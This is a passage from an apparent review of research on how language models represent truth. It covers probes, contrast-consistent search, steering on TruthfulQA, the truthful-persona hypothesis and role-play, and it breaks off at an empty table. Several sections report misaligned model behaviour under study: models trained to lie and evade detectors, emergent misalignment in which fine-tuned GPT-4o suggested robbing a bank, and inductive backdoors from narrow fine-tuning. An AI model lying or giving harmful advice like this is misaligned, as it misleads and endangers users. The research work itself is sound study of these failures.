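Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability stayed close to 0.5 for most answers and was poorly calibrated, but 20 examples made it reasonably accurate. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, perhaps because correct answers recur among the samples while errors vary. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, larger models did not do worse than smaller ones when they could see the lettered options before choosing, so the decline that Lin and colleagues found depends partly on the question format.

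Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions scored 0.86, where chance is 0.5. With no further training, they scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.61 on completing passages. To check whether the predictors had only learned which questions are hard for any model, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The 2023 proposal about truthful authors relies on a similar prediction from the question alone.

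These results show that models have usable information about which answers are right. The results don't separate truth from consensus, since Kadavath and colleagues describe the question as whether an answer is correct according to humans.

### Searching for truth without labels

Training on human text can distort a model's answer to "is this true?" just as it can distort any other output. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in the model's activations instead, without using labels for which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the logical fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

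1. Write each yes–no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the word "Yes" or "No".
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
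5. Adjust the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. The loss is 0.01 if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction represents "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

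"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested six models on ten datasets. Its averages exclude one model, T0, which had already trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, a probe trained without labels was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own outputs were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and an ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. For GPT-J, the only one of the six with the same basic design as GPT-3, the probe trained without labels scored 61.7% and the outputs 56.0%. When trained only on Amazon product reviews, the same kind of probe averaged 71.8% on the other datasets.

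Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to store the right answer even when it gave the wrong one. However, the unusual format may have caused the drop, because they found that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect.

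In many of the datasets, the questions were about the text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive or what topic a news article covered. The results therefore concern reading comprehension at least as much as facts about the world.

### Training a classifier on activations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested factual knowledge more directly. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through a model and trained a small neural network to classify it as true or false from the activations of a single layer. They trained this classifier on five topics and tested it on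 the sixth.

With OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% at the best layer. With LLaMA-2-7b it was 83%, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. A classifier that used representations of the same sentences from BERT, an older language model, also got 54%, so there were no obvious stylistic differences between the true and false sentences.

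The classifier was less reliable on sentences the model wrote itself. On 245 factual claims generated by OPT, about half of them true, its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. It rated too many plausible sentences as true, and raising the threshold for "true" brought the best accuracy to 71%.

Azaria and Mitchell also suggest that a model would represent truth because a sentence's truth helps predict what follows it. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by something about the other planets. Ravfogel and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in 2025.

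"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023) explains how a model could represent a statement as false and still produce it. Because the model writes one token at a time, it can begin a sentence that it can't easily finish correctly, and it can evaluate the whole sentence only after writing it. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

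### A direction shared across topics

Marks and Tegmark asked whether a single direction in a model's activations could separate true from false statements of very different kinds. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. They also included negated and combined versions of some of these statements.

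Marks and Tegmark first located the activations that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They gave the model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the final position of the prompt, and the end of the statement, where the model could have combined information from the whole claim.

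To find a direction, they averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false statements, and subtracted:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe classifies a new statement as true if its representation lies far enough along the direction θ. This method is simpler than logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. When another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression can tilt the direction to get a cleaner boundary.

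In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of sentences share very little vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words. This generalization was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, which grouped number comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".

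To test whether the model uses this information, Marks and Tegmark added the direction θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement as true or false. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as unaltered statements of the opposite truth value. With a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Directions found by logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although they were about as accurate when used as probes.

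These figures are less impressive next to the 0.70 and 0.54 scored by a control direction, which was based on whether text was probable and taken from sentences that made no factual claims. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words, so the intervention can't cleanly separate the two.

### Steering a model's answers

Language models are rarely asked to label statements as true. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA to test whether a truth direction also affects ordinary answers. They trained a linear probe on each attention head, the part of the network that carries information from one token to another, to separate true answers from false ones. The data were 5,918 pairs of questions and reference answers. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

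They then selected the most accurate heads, 48 in the main setting, and found the difference-of-means direction for each. At every token of the model's answer, they shifted each selected head's output along its direction. The table shows the results on questions they had not used to find the directions. The combined score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

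| Model | True, before | True, after | Combined, before | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32% | 45% | 31% | 42% |
| Alpaca | 33% | 67% | 33% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 56% | 89% | 52% | 74% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Shifting LLaMA-7B in a random direction left its combined score almost unchanged, at 31%, and shifting it in the direction found by contrast-consistent search raised the score only to 33%. The same shifts also improved multiple-choice results on other tests. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose from 36% to 40%.

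Some of the gain on TruthfulQA came from more cautious answers. Judging by the figures, the informative share of Vicuna's answers fell from about 93% to 84%, and stronger shifts made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often. Putting examples in LLaMA's prompt also raised the combined score, to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering when both methods used the same 5% of the questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that pre-training gives a model information about real-world truth even when its output is false. They cite a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's answers. But the comparison favors the probe, because it only had to judge an answer someone else had written, where guessing gives 50%, while the model had to write one.

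### Statements containing "not"

If a probe detects truth, adding "not" to a statement should reverse the probe's classification. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. It classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", a classifier trained only on affirmative statements scored 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the scientific facts to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original classifiers had probably learned another feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

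A probe that detected nothing would score about 50%, so a score well below that suggests it detected something. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the other feature may be how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. A close association tends to go with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France".

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional space in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B, and that the direction separating true from false is different for negated statements than for affirmative ones.

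A simplified example shows how this produces the failure. In it, the first coordinate is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The second coordinate is 2 for true affirmative statements and −2 for false ones, and its signs are reversed for negated statements.

| Statement | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) |
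| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 3, so it classifies the true statement as false and the false one as true. If the probe is trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinate averages out, leaving only the general truth coordinate.

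This would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites. It may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra data helped so little, since they added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones. The example doesn't apply exactly to their work, because their classifier was a small neural network. They also used only the last few layers, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had worked best on earlier ones.

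Using the two-dimensional account, Bürger and colleagues classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and detected lies in more realistic scenarios about as well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad later argued, in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), that earlier probing methods rest on three flawed assumptions. Studying 16 models, they found that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites, so they used a probe with more than two classes.

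Lie detection has also proved less reliable than the early figures suggested. *Did you lie?* trained 13 models to make claims that contradicted their own written reasoning. When a prompt told a model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the model had been trained to lie.

### Finding the wrong feature

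*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) describes a weakness of contrast-consistent search. The loss rewards consistency, but properties other than truth are also consistent. A probe could track any yes–no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 whenever an animal appears, and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be zero, the lowest possible, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never close to 0.5, yet it would have learned nothing about the answers.

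The method finds whichever of these features is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between the words "Yes" and "No", and that the method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. That was roughly true of the datasets Burns and colleagues used, where the direction of greatest variation within the pairs alone gave 70.1% accuracy. On other data, the most prominent remaining feature could be something else, which would be hard to notice without labels.

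Training a probe on labeled statements removes this problem but leaves another, which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. On uncontroversial statements, a probe that detects whether people commonly say something would score just as well as one that detects whether it is true.

There is some evidence that these probes don't simply detect how probable a text is. Azaria and Mitchell compared their classifier with the probability that OPT assigned to whole sentences. OPT made "The Earth is flat" thousands of times more probable than "The world is round and rotates", yet the classifier gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 62%. But they chose these examples by hand. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text with no factual content to separate endings that a model assigned high probability from ones it assigned low probability. These probes identified true statements accurately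 on datasets where true statements tend to be more probable, but did worse than chance on some others, including ones where true statements tend to be less probable.

A commonly believed claim can still be an improbable sequence of words, so these controls don't rule out that the direction represents popular belief instead of truth. The probes of Li and colleagues are better evidence, because the false answers in TruthfulQA are often popular ones. But those probes may detect how an answer is phrased instead of whether it is true, since cautious replies count as true. Li and colleagues also split the question–answer pairs at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and the test data.

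### What is true and what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on claims whose truth and plausibility conflict. The study used OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both have released their training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at many points during pre-training, so researchers can follow one model as it learns.

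The prompt contained claims that were obviously true or false, each labelled as such, for example "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then judged a claim that was not obvious, drawn from one of two sets. One set had 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or that silver conducts electricity better than copper. The other had 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". The labelled examples fit both "say True if it is true" and "say True if it sounds true", so only the test claims show which rule the model followed. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers and averaged the results over four random choices of examples.

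Across pre-training checkpoints, the models switched back and forth between judging claims by their truth and judging them by how plausible they sounded. More pre-training did not steadily improve their ability to tell truth from plausibility.

The same thing happened in the other tests, where a shallow pattern and the correct rule also led to different answers. The clearest figures come from an arithmetic test in which the answers to the example problems ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the correct answer to the test problem broke the sequence. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

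Wen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the switching. The models' accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable, so they were not getting worse in general. The switching also appeared in the models' probabilities, so it did not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. One more training step barely changed the results, so a checkpoint's behaviour was not a momentary fluctuation. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the switching in the arithmetic test but did not eliminate it.

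The researchers suggest that general rules compete for a network's limited capacity with the shallow patterns it learned earlier, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevail. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they continued training OLMo3-32B on data that had favoured one or the other in the original run, and the model adopted the corresponding behaviour. They did not repeat the experiment for truth. Larger models followed the general rule more often across the tests, but still switched between the two on harder tasks.

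The truth test measures the model's answers, not its activations, so it can't show whether a truth direction disappears and returns or whether the model only stops using it. The test may also be flawed because the right answer is always "True" for the surprising truths and always "False" for the misconceptions. A model that drifted toward saying "True" would score better on the truths and worse on the misconceptions, even if it handled truth the same way as before. Villuri and colleagues found this kind of bias in the small model that answered YES to everything.

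Even so, if both rules are available to the same model, and which one it follows can change within a short stretch of training, then having a truth direction is not enough to make its answers true. Most of the studies from 2022 and 2023 probe a single checkpoint, and this finding suggests that their results may not hold for the same model slightly earlier or later in training.

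## 2023: the proposal that models learn to recognise truthful authors

If one direction in a model's activations separates true from false statements on unrelated topics, the true statements in the training text probably have something in common. In October 2023, Joshi and colleagues proposed that they come from similar kinds of authors. Writers who tend to be right also tend to share other traits, such as a formal style. A model that learns to recognise such a writer can predict that the writer will make a true statement, even on a subject where its training text included none of that writer's work.

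### From authors to groups of authors

The proposal builds on Andreas's idea that a model has to infer who is writing. Andreas uses a standard philosophical model of authors, in which people have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, form an intention to communicate something based on these, and then write a text. A language model is given only the text. But if a passage presents the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, the model has to guess what else the author believes in order to predict the next sentence, even though hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient.

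Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without their star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked the reviewer's attitude, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was high or low. When the researchers fixed this unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. So training on text alone can produce an internal variable that describes the author and controls what the network writes.

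Recognising individual authors is not enough to explain a general sense of truth, because no author writes truthfully about everything. Joshi and colleagues therefore add a second level. They call each source of text an agent, and a group of agents with shared traits a persona. In their example, the BBC and the New York Times belong to a truthful persona, and InfoWars and a website called Before It's News belong to an untruthful one. They write the process that generates the training text as:

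θ_agent ~ p_agent(· | λ_persona)

x ~ p_text(· | θ_agent)

Here λ_persona describes the group, θ_agent describes one agent's beliefs and style, x is a statement by that agent, and "~" means "is drawn at random from". Agents within a group differ, but they are more like one another than like agents from other groups.

A calculation shows why the second level matters. Suppose half of all authors belong to a truthful group, whose members are right 90% of the time on every topic, and the other half belong to an untruthful group, whose members are right 10% of the time. After an author makes one true statement, there is a 90% chance that the author belongs to the truthful group. The chance that the author's next statement, on a different topic, is also true is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two true statements, it rises to 89%. Now suppose there are no groups, and each author is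 90% reliable on a random half of all topics and 10% reliable on the rest. A true statement about vaccines is then no evidence of the author's reliability on history, so the chance that the author's next statement, about history, is true stays at 50%.

The hypothesis is that a model infers from the context which persona is writing, represents that persona in its activations, and continues the text accordingly, and that it can do this only if truthful authors share recognisable features. The context can be as short as a question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" leads a model to the truthful persona, while "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" leads it to the untruthful one, which accepts the premise and explains it.

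Andreas had already made a similar argument from TruthfulQA's professor prompt. GPT-3 gave more true answers with this prompt, even though it contained no facts about the questions. Andreas took this as evidence that the model could distinguish truth from falsehood and favoured the truth when the supposed author wanted to inform. But most of the extra true answers were uninformative, so they may only show that GPT-3 could imitate a cautious professor.

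### Predicting truthfulness from the question

If a model infers a persona from the question, its activations should indicate, before it starts answering, whether the answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues tested this on the instruction-following model Alpaca. They recorded its activations as it processed each TruthfulQA question, generated an answer with greedy decoding, and labelled the answer true or false with GPT-judge, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to grade TruthfulQA answers. They then trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the label from the activations for the question alone, and tested the probes on the other half.

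The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. The researchers calculated it for each label and averaged the two scores, weighted by how common each label was, since most of Alpaca's answers were false. Scores rose as the model processed more of the question. Probes on the fixed instruction before the question did no better than guessing. A probe on the last token of the finished answer did only slightly better than one on the question.

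Joshi and colleagues scored the probe separately within the six largest categories to check whether it had merely learned which topics Alpaca is bad at. It did better than guessing in five of the six. It worked much better on economics than on stereotypes. They suggest this difference may mean that the text contains several smaller groups of truthful authors instead of one large one.

The probe may still have detected something other than a persona. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer trivia correctly. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) made similar predictions by using a probe on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. This probe used the difference between a model's average activations on trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong.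 Without further training, the probe also predicted success on questions about the countries cities are in, notable people's birth years and Olympic medallists. On birth years, it beat the best alternative method by 10–22 points on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It failed on mathematical word problems.

Few websites spread false birth years for politicians, so a question about a politician's birth year gives a model little reason to infer an untruthful author. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found seems to reflect the model's confidence, because models that replied "I don't know" did so mostly on questions with low scores. The Alpaca probe could also be detecting confidence, or it could be detecting false assumptions in the questions. Joshi and colleagues think it probably detects either false assumptions or style. The probe result fits the persona hypothesis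 but does little to favour it over these alternatives.

### Training on true answers and on false ones

The second experiment tested whether a persona controls what the model writes. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on the true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. They fine-tuned another copy on the false answers. The questions have little to do with one another, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model answer that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. The researchers argue that if training on true answers still makes the model more truthful on the test questions, it must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

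They also trained two control models on the same number of question–answer pairs from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two question-answering datasets. Neither dataset is about popular myths, so training on them should make a model better at answering questions in general without changing which persona it imitates. They then tested every model on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-Bench, after removing topics that also appear in TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of true answers, with 95% confidence intervals, rounded to whole numbers.

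| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human ratings | BIG-Bench, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 ± 7 | 32 ± 7 | 54 ± 11 |
| True answers | 74 ± 7 | 58 ± 8 | 59 ± 11 |
| False answers | 10 ± 5 | 7 ± 4 | 31 ± 10 |
| TriviaQA | 24 ± 7 | 15 ± 5 | 45 ± 11 |
| MS MARCO | 38 ± 7 | 21 ± 6 | 49 ± 11 |

On TruthfulQA, training on true answers nearly doubled the share of true answers, and training on false answers reduced it to almost zero. Truthfulness also improved on categories that the researchers had left out of training, such as law and nutrition, where the model did almost as well as one trained on every category. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, and even 20 examples in the prompt, with no training, raised truthfulness substantially. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning mostly selects a persona the model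 already has.

The automatic grader, GPT-judge, gave higher scores than the human graders did, especially to the model trained on true answers. It measured an improvement of 35 percentage points, compared with 26 from the human graders. GPT-judge was trained on TruthfulQA answers, so it may have scored Alpaca higher partly because Alpaca's answers sounded like them.

The hypothesis doesn't fully explain the result of the TriviaQA control. TriviaQA's answers are also true, yet training on them made Alpaca less truthful by both measures, and by more than the margin of error. If any true answers could lead the model to the truthful persona, these should have helped. Joshi and colleagues would reply that no popular falsehood competes with a typical trivia answer, so the data don't distinguish truthful authors from untruthful ones. A simpler possibility is that the model learns from trivia answers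 to always name something, and so handles a question badly when the right reply is that nothing happens or that nobody knows.

The BIG-Bench results matter most for the claim that truthfulness spreads, because these questions come from a different source. Training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, or about four questions. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 20. The drop of 23 points after training on false answers is too large to be chance. The comparison with the controls supports the hypothesis somewhat more. The model trained on true answers scored 10 points higher than the MS MARCO model and 14 higher than the TriviaQA one, but those differences are also within the margin of error.

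The experiment shows that untruthfulness spreads beyond the benchmark, but is inconclusive about whether truthfulness does. A model can answer wrongly with any plausible falsehood, but to answer correctly it has to know the answer, and fine-tuning on unrelated questions can't supply knowledge that a small model lacks. A truthful persona could therefore exist and still add little on new questions. But without a reliable improvement beyond the benchmark, the experiment is weaker evidence about why models answer truthfully than the TruthfulQA figures suggest.

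### An arithmetic world with reliable and unreliable authors

It is hard to control who writes what on the internet, so Joshi and colleagues tested the second part of their hypothesis on invented arithmetic. Each operator has two readings, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true reading, addition, and 1 under the false one, subtraction. The equations come from simulated writers, called agents. For each operator, a truthful agent has a probability between 80% and 100% of using the true reading, and an untruthful agent has a probability between 0% and 20%. Each line of the training text names an agent and then gives an equation. The researchers trained small four-layer networks to predict this text.

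The first experiment had four agents and 8 to 20 operators. In one version, two agents were truthful on every operator and two on none. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so no group was reliable throughout. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the network would give the true answer, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when a truthful group existed, but this follows almost directly from the design. If there is a truthful group, a probe can succeed on new operators using only the agent's name. Otherwise, what it learned from the first half of the operators doesn't predict how the same agents will behave on the rest.

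The second experiment is more informative. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in the training text, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. The table shows which reading each agent mostly used.

| Agent | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a truthful group | true | true | true | true |
| B, with a truthful group | true | true | true | true |
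| C, with a truthful group | false | false | false | false |
| A, without one | true | true | false | false |
| B, without one | false | false | true | true |
| C, without one | false | true | false | true |
| D, both versions | false | false | false | not in training |
| E, both versions | false | false | true | not in training |
| F, both versions | false | true | true | not in training |
| G, both versions | true | true | true | not in training |

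Joshi and colleagues then had the network complete equations in which D, E, F and G used operator 4. When a truthful group existed, the probability of the true answer rose steadily from D to G. The network gave the true answer for G and the false one for D, although its training data had no examples of either using that operator. Without a truthful group there was no clear pattern, and the network tended to give the false answer even for G. Joshi and colleagues point out that G most resembles A, because the two match on operators 1 and 2, and that A misreads operator 4.

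How often agents used operator 4 correctly can't explain the difference. In both versions, two of the three agents that used it in the training text interpreted it correctly, so a network that only matched frequencies would favour the true answer equally for every new agent. The trained network's answer instead depended on which group an agent resembled, which is the best evidence for the mechanism that Joshi and colleagues propose.

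This result also limits what the mechanism can explain. The network extended D's falsehoods as readily as G's truths. Since the researchers had assigned "true" and "false" at random, the "truthful" agents had only their agreement with one another in common. A network would learn to recognise the members of a cult equally well if they all agreed. For the mechanism to favour truth, real authors who are right must resemble one another, and the model must infer that one of them is answering when someone asks it a plain question.

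Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network first infers the persona and then calculates only that persona's answer, or calculates both answers and chooses between them. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false one, just before the first digit on which the two differ. If the answers are 23 and 26, for instance, each probe reads the second digit as the network processes the 2. For agent D, the probes were right 93% of the time for the true answer and 96% for the false one. For agent G, the figures were 100% and 79%. Probes for the result of an unrelated operator were right at most 48% of the time.

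The model therefore seems to work out both answers whoever is writing. Joshi and colleagues think this could explain why a little fine-tuning has such a large effect, since it only has to change which answer the model gives. The probes show that both answers are present, but not what determines which one the model gives. The researchers did not repeat the test on a large model.

Real text differs from this setting in several ways. Every equation here names its agent, but a language model has to infer the author from the writing. The networks discussed by Andreas do this in simple cases. Real experts often disagree, unlike the truthful agents here, who agree on nearly everything. The researchers also made the true and false readings about equally hard to compute, so that neither would be easier to learn. They acknowledge that truth might be simpler to model in real text, a possibility that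 Krestnikov tested in 2026.

### Truthfulness or the style of a benchmark

Joshi and colleagues do not say which features define the truthful persona, and they accept that the features may be superficial. They noticed one candidate in TruthfulQA, where many questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the correct answer.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how well surface features predict whether an answer is correct. They used the 790 questions in a newer version of TruthfulQA that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect one. For each answer they recorded six features, including its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. A simple classifier given only these features, without the questions, told correct answers from incorrect ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. About 25% of the true answers begin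 with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

Namjoo and colleagues then trained classifiers on the activations of nine models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers, and tested them on 131 new questions about similar misconceptions. In these, the false answers had the features that usually mark true ones in TruthfulQA, and the true answers were plain assertions. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance. The one for Llama-3.2-3B was right 27% of the time, against 63% on questions written without regard to these features. When they trained it on a version of TruthfulQA with most of the style cues removed, its accuracy on the 131 questions rose to 45%.

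A model fine-tuned to write answers can exploit the same regularities as a classifier. Alpaca could have learned to deny a question's premise when fine-tuned on true answers, and to accept it when fine-tuned on false ones. Either habit would carry over to every category of TruthfulQA, even if the model had no notion of a truthful author. Accepting the premise would also produce falsehoods on BIG-Bench, where the questions also concern misconceptions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the benchmark's developers checked in 2021 and 2022 and found little sign that models were exploiting such shortcuts. But those checks concerned multiple-choice tests, so they are weak evidence about a model trained on hundreds of the benchmark's answers.

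A habit of denying false premises does make answers to TruthfulQA truer, so the improvement that human raters found was real, but it may not extend to questions where the surprising claim is correct. A test on surprising truths, such as those Wen and colleagues later used, would distinguish a model that imitates truthful authors from one that has learned to reject surprising claims.

The persona hypothesis is also so broad that it is hard to refute, since almost any feature that true texts share could define a persona. For example, Joshi and colleagues point out that a model could group authors by the verdicts of fact-checking sites, and they count this as a form of the hypothesis. The hypothesis does make one testable prediction, which is that models won't be truthful in contexts where the training text contains no true statements.

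### Bad advice that spreads

Later experiments on much larger models also found that training on false answers has wide effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

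To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only a small share of text. They looked for features that had become more active after the training and identified ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They call the most effective one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also reversed the bad behaviour. Alpaca, too, needed relatively few examples.

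Models can also group authors by traits unrelated to honesty. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. It then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Saarikivi, a reader who commented on the result, endorses an explanation very close to the persona hypothesis, which is that the pre-training text includes many 19th-century writers but probably nobody who writes like one only when naming birds.

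It is less clear whether such personas come from human authors. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for the source of similar features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning them on question–answer pairs generated from the same content did. The format of the training examples evidently matters, as well as the kind of author they suggest.

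### Does a model in character believe what it says?

The persona hypothesis does not explain how the author a model imitates relates to the truth directions described in the previous section. A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what the imitated author would assert. If so, a model playing someone with false beliefs should represent those beliefs as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras.

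For each character, the researchers compared two kinds of statement now known to be false, those the character would have believed and those the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If playing Darwin changes what the model treats as true, the first statement should start to look true and the second should not. The researchers measured this with truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

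The researchers also tested how firmly the model held to a claim. In one test, they presented the claim as the model's own statement, told it that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it still affirmed the claim. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

With only a prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three kinds of fine-tuning. The lightest used 300 question–answer pairs in the character's voice. A deeper method, called Open Character Training, began with a written description of the character's outlook and also trained the model on the character's reflections about itself. The third, included for comparison, produced emergent misalignment by training the model on bad medical advice. The table gives the results for Llama.

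| Fine-tuning | Probe shift toward "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
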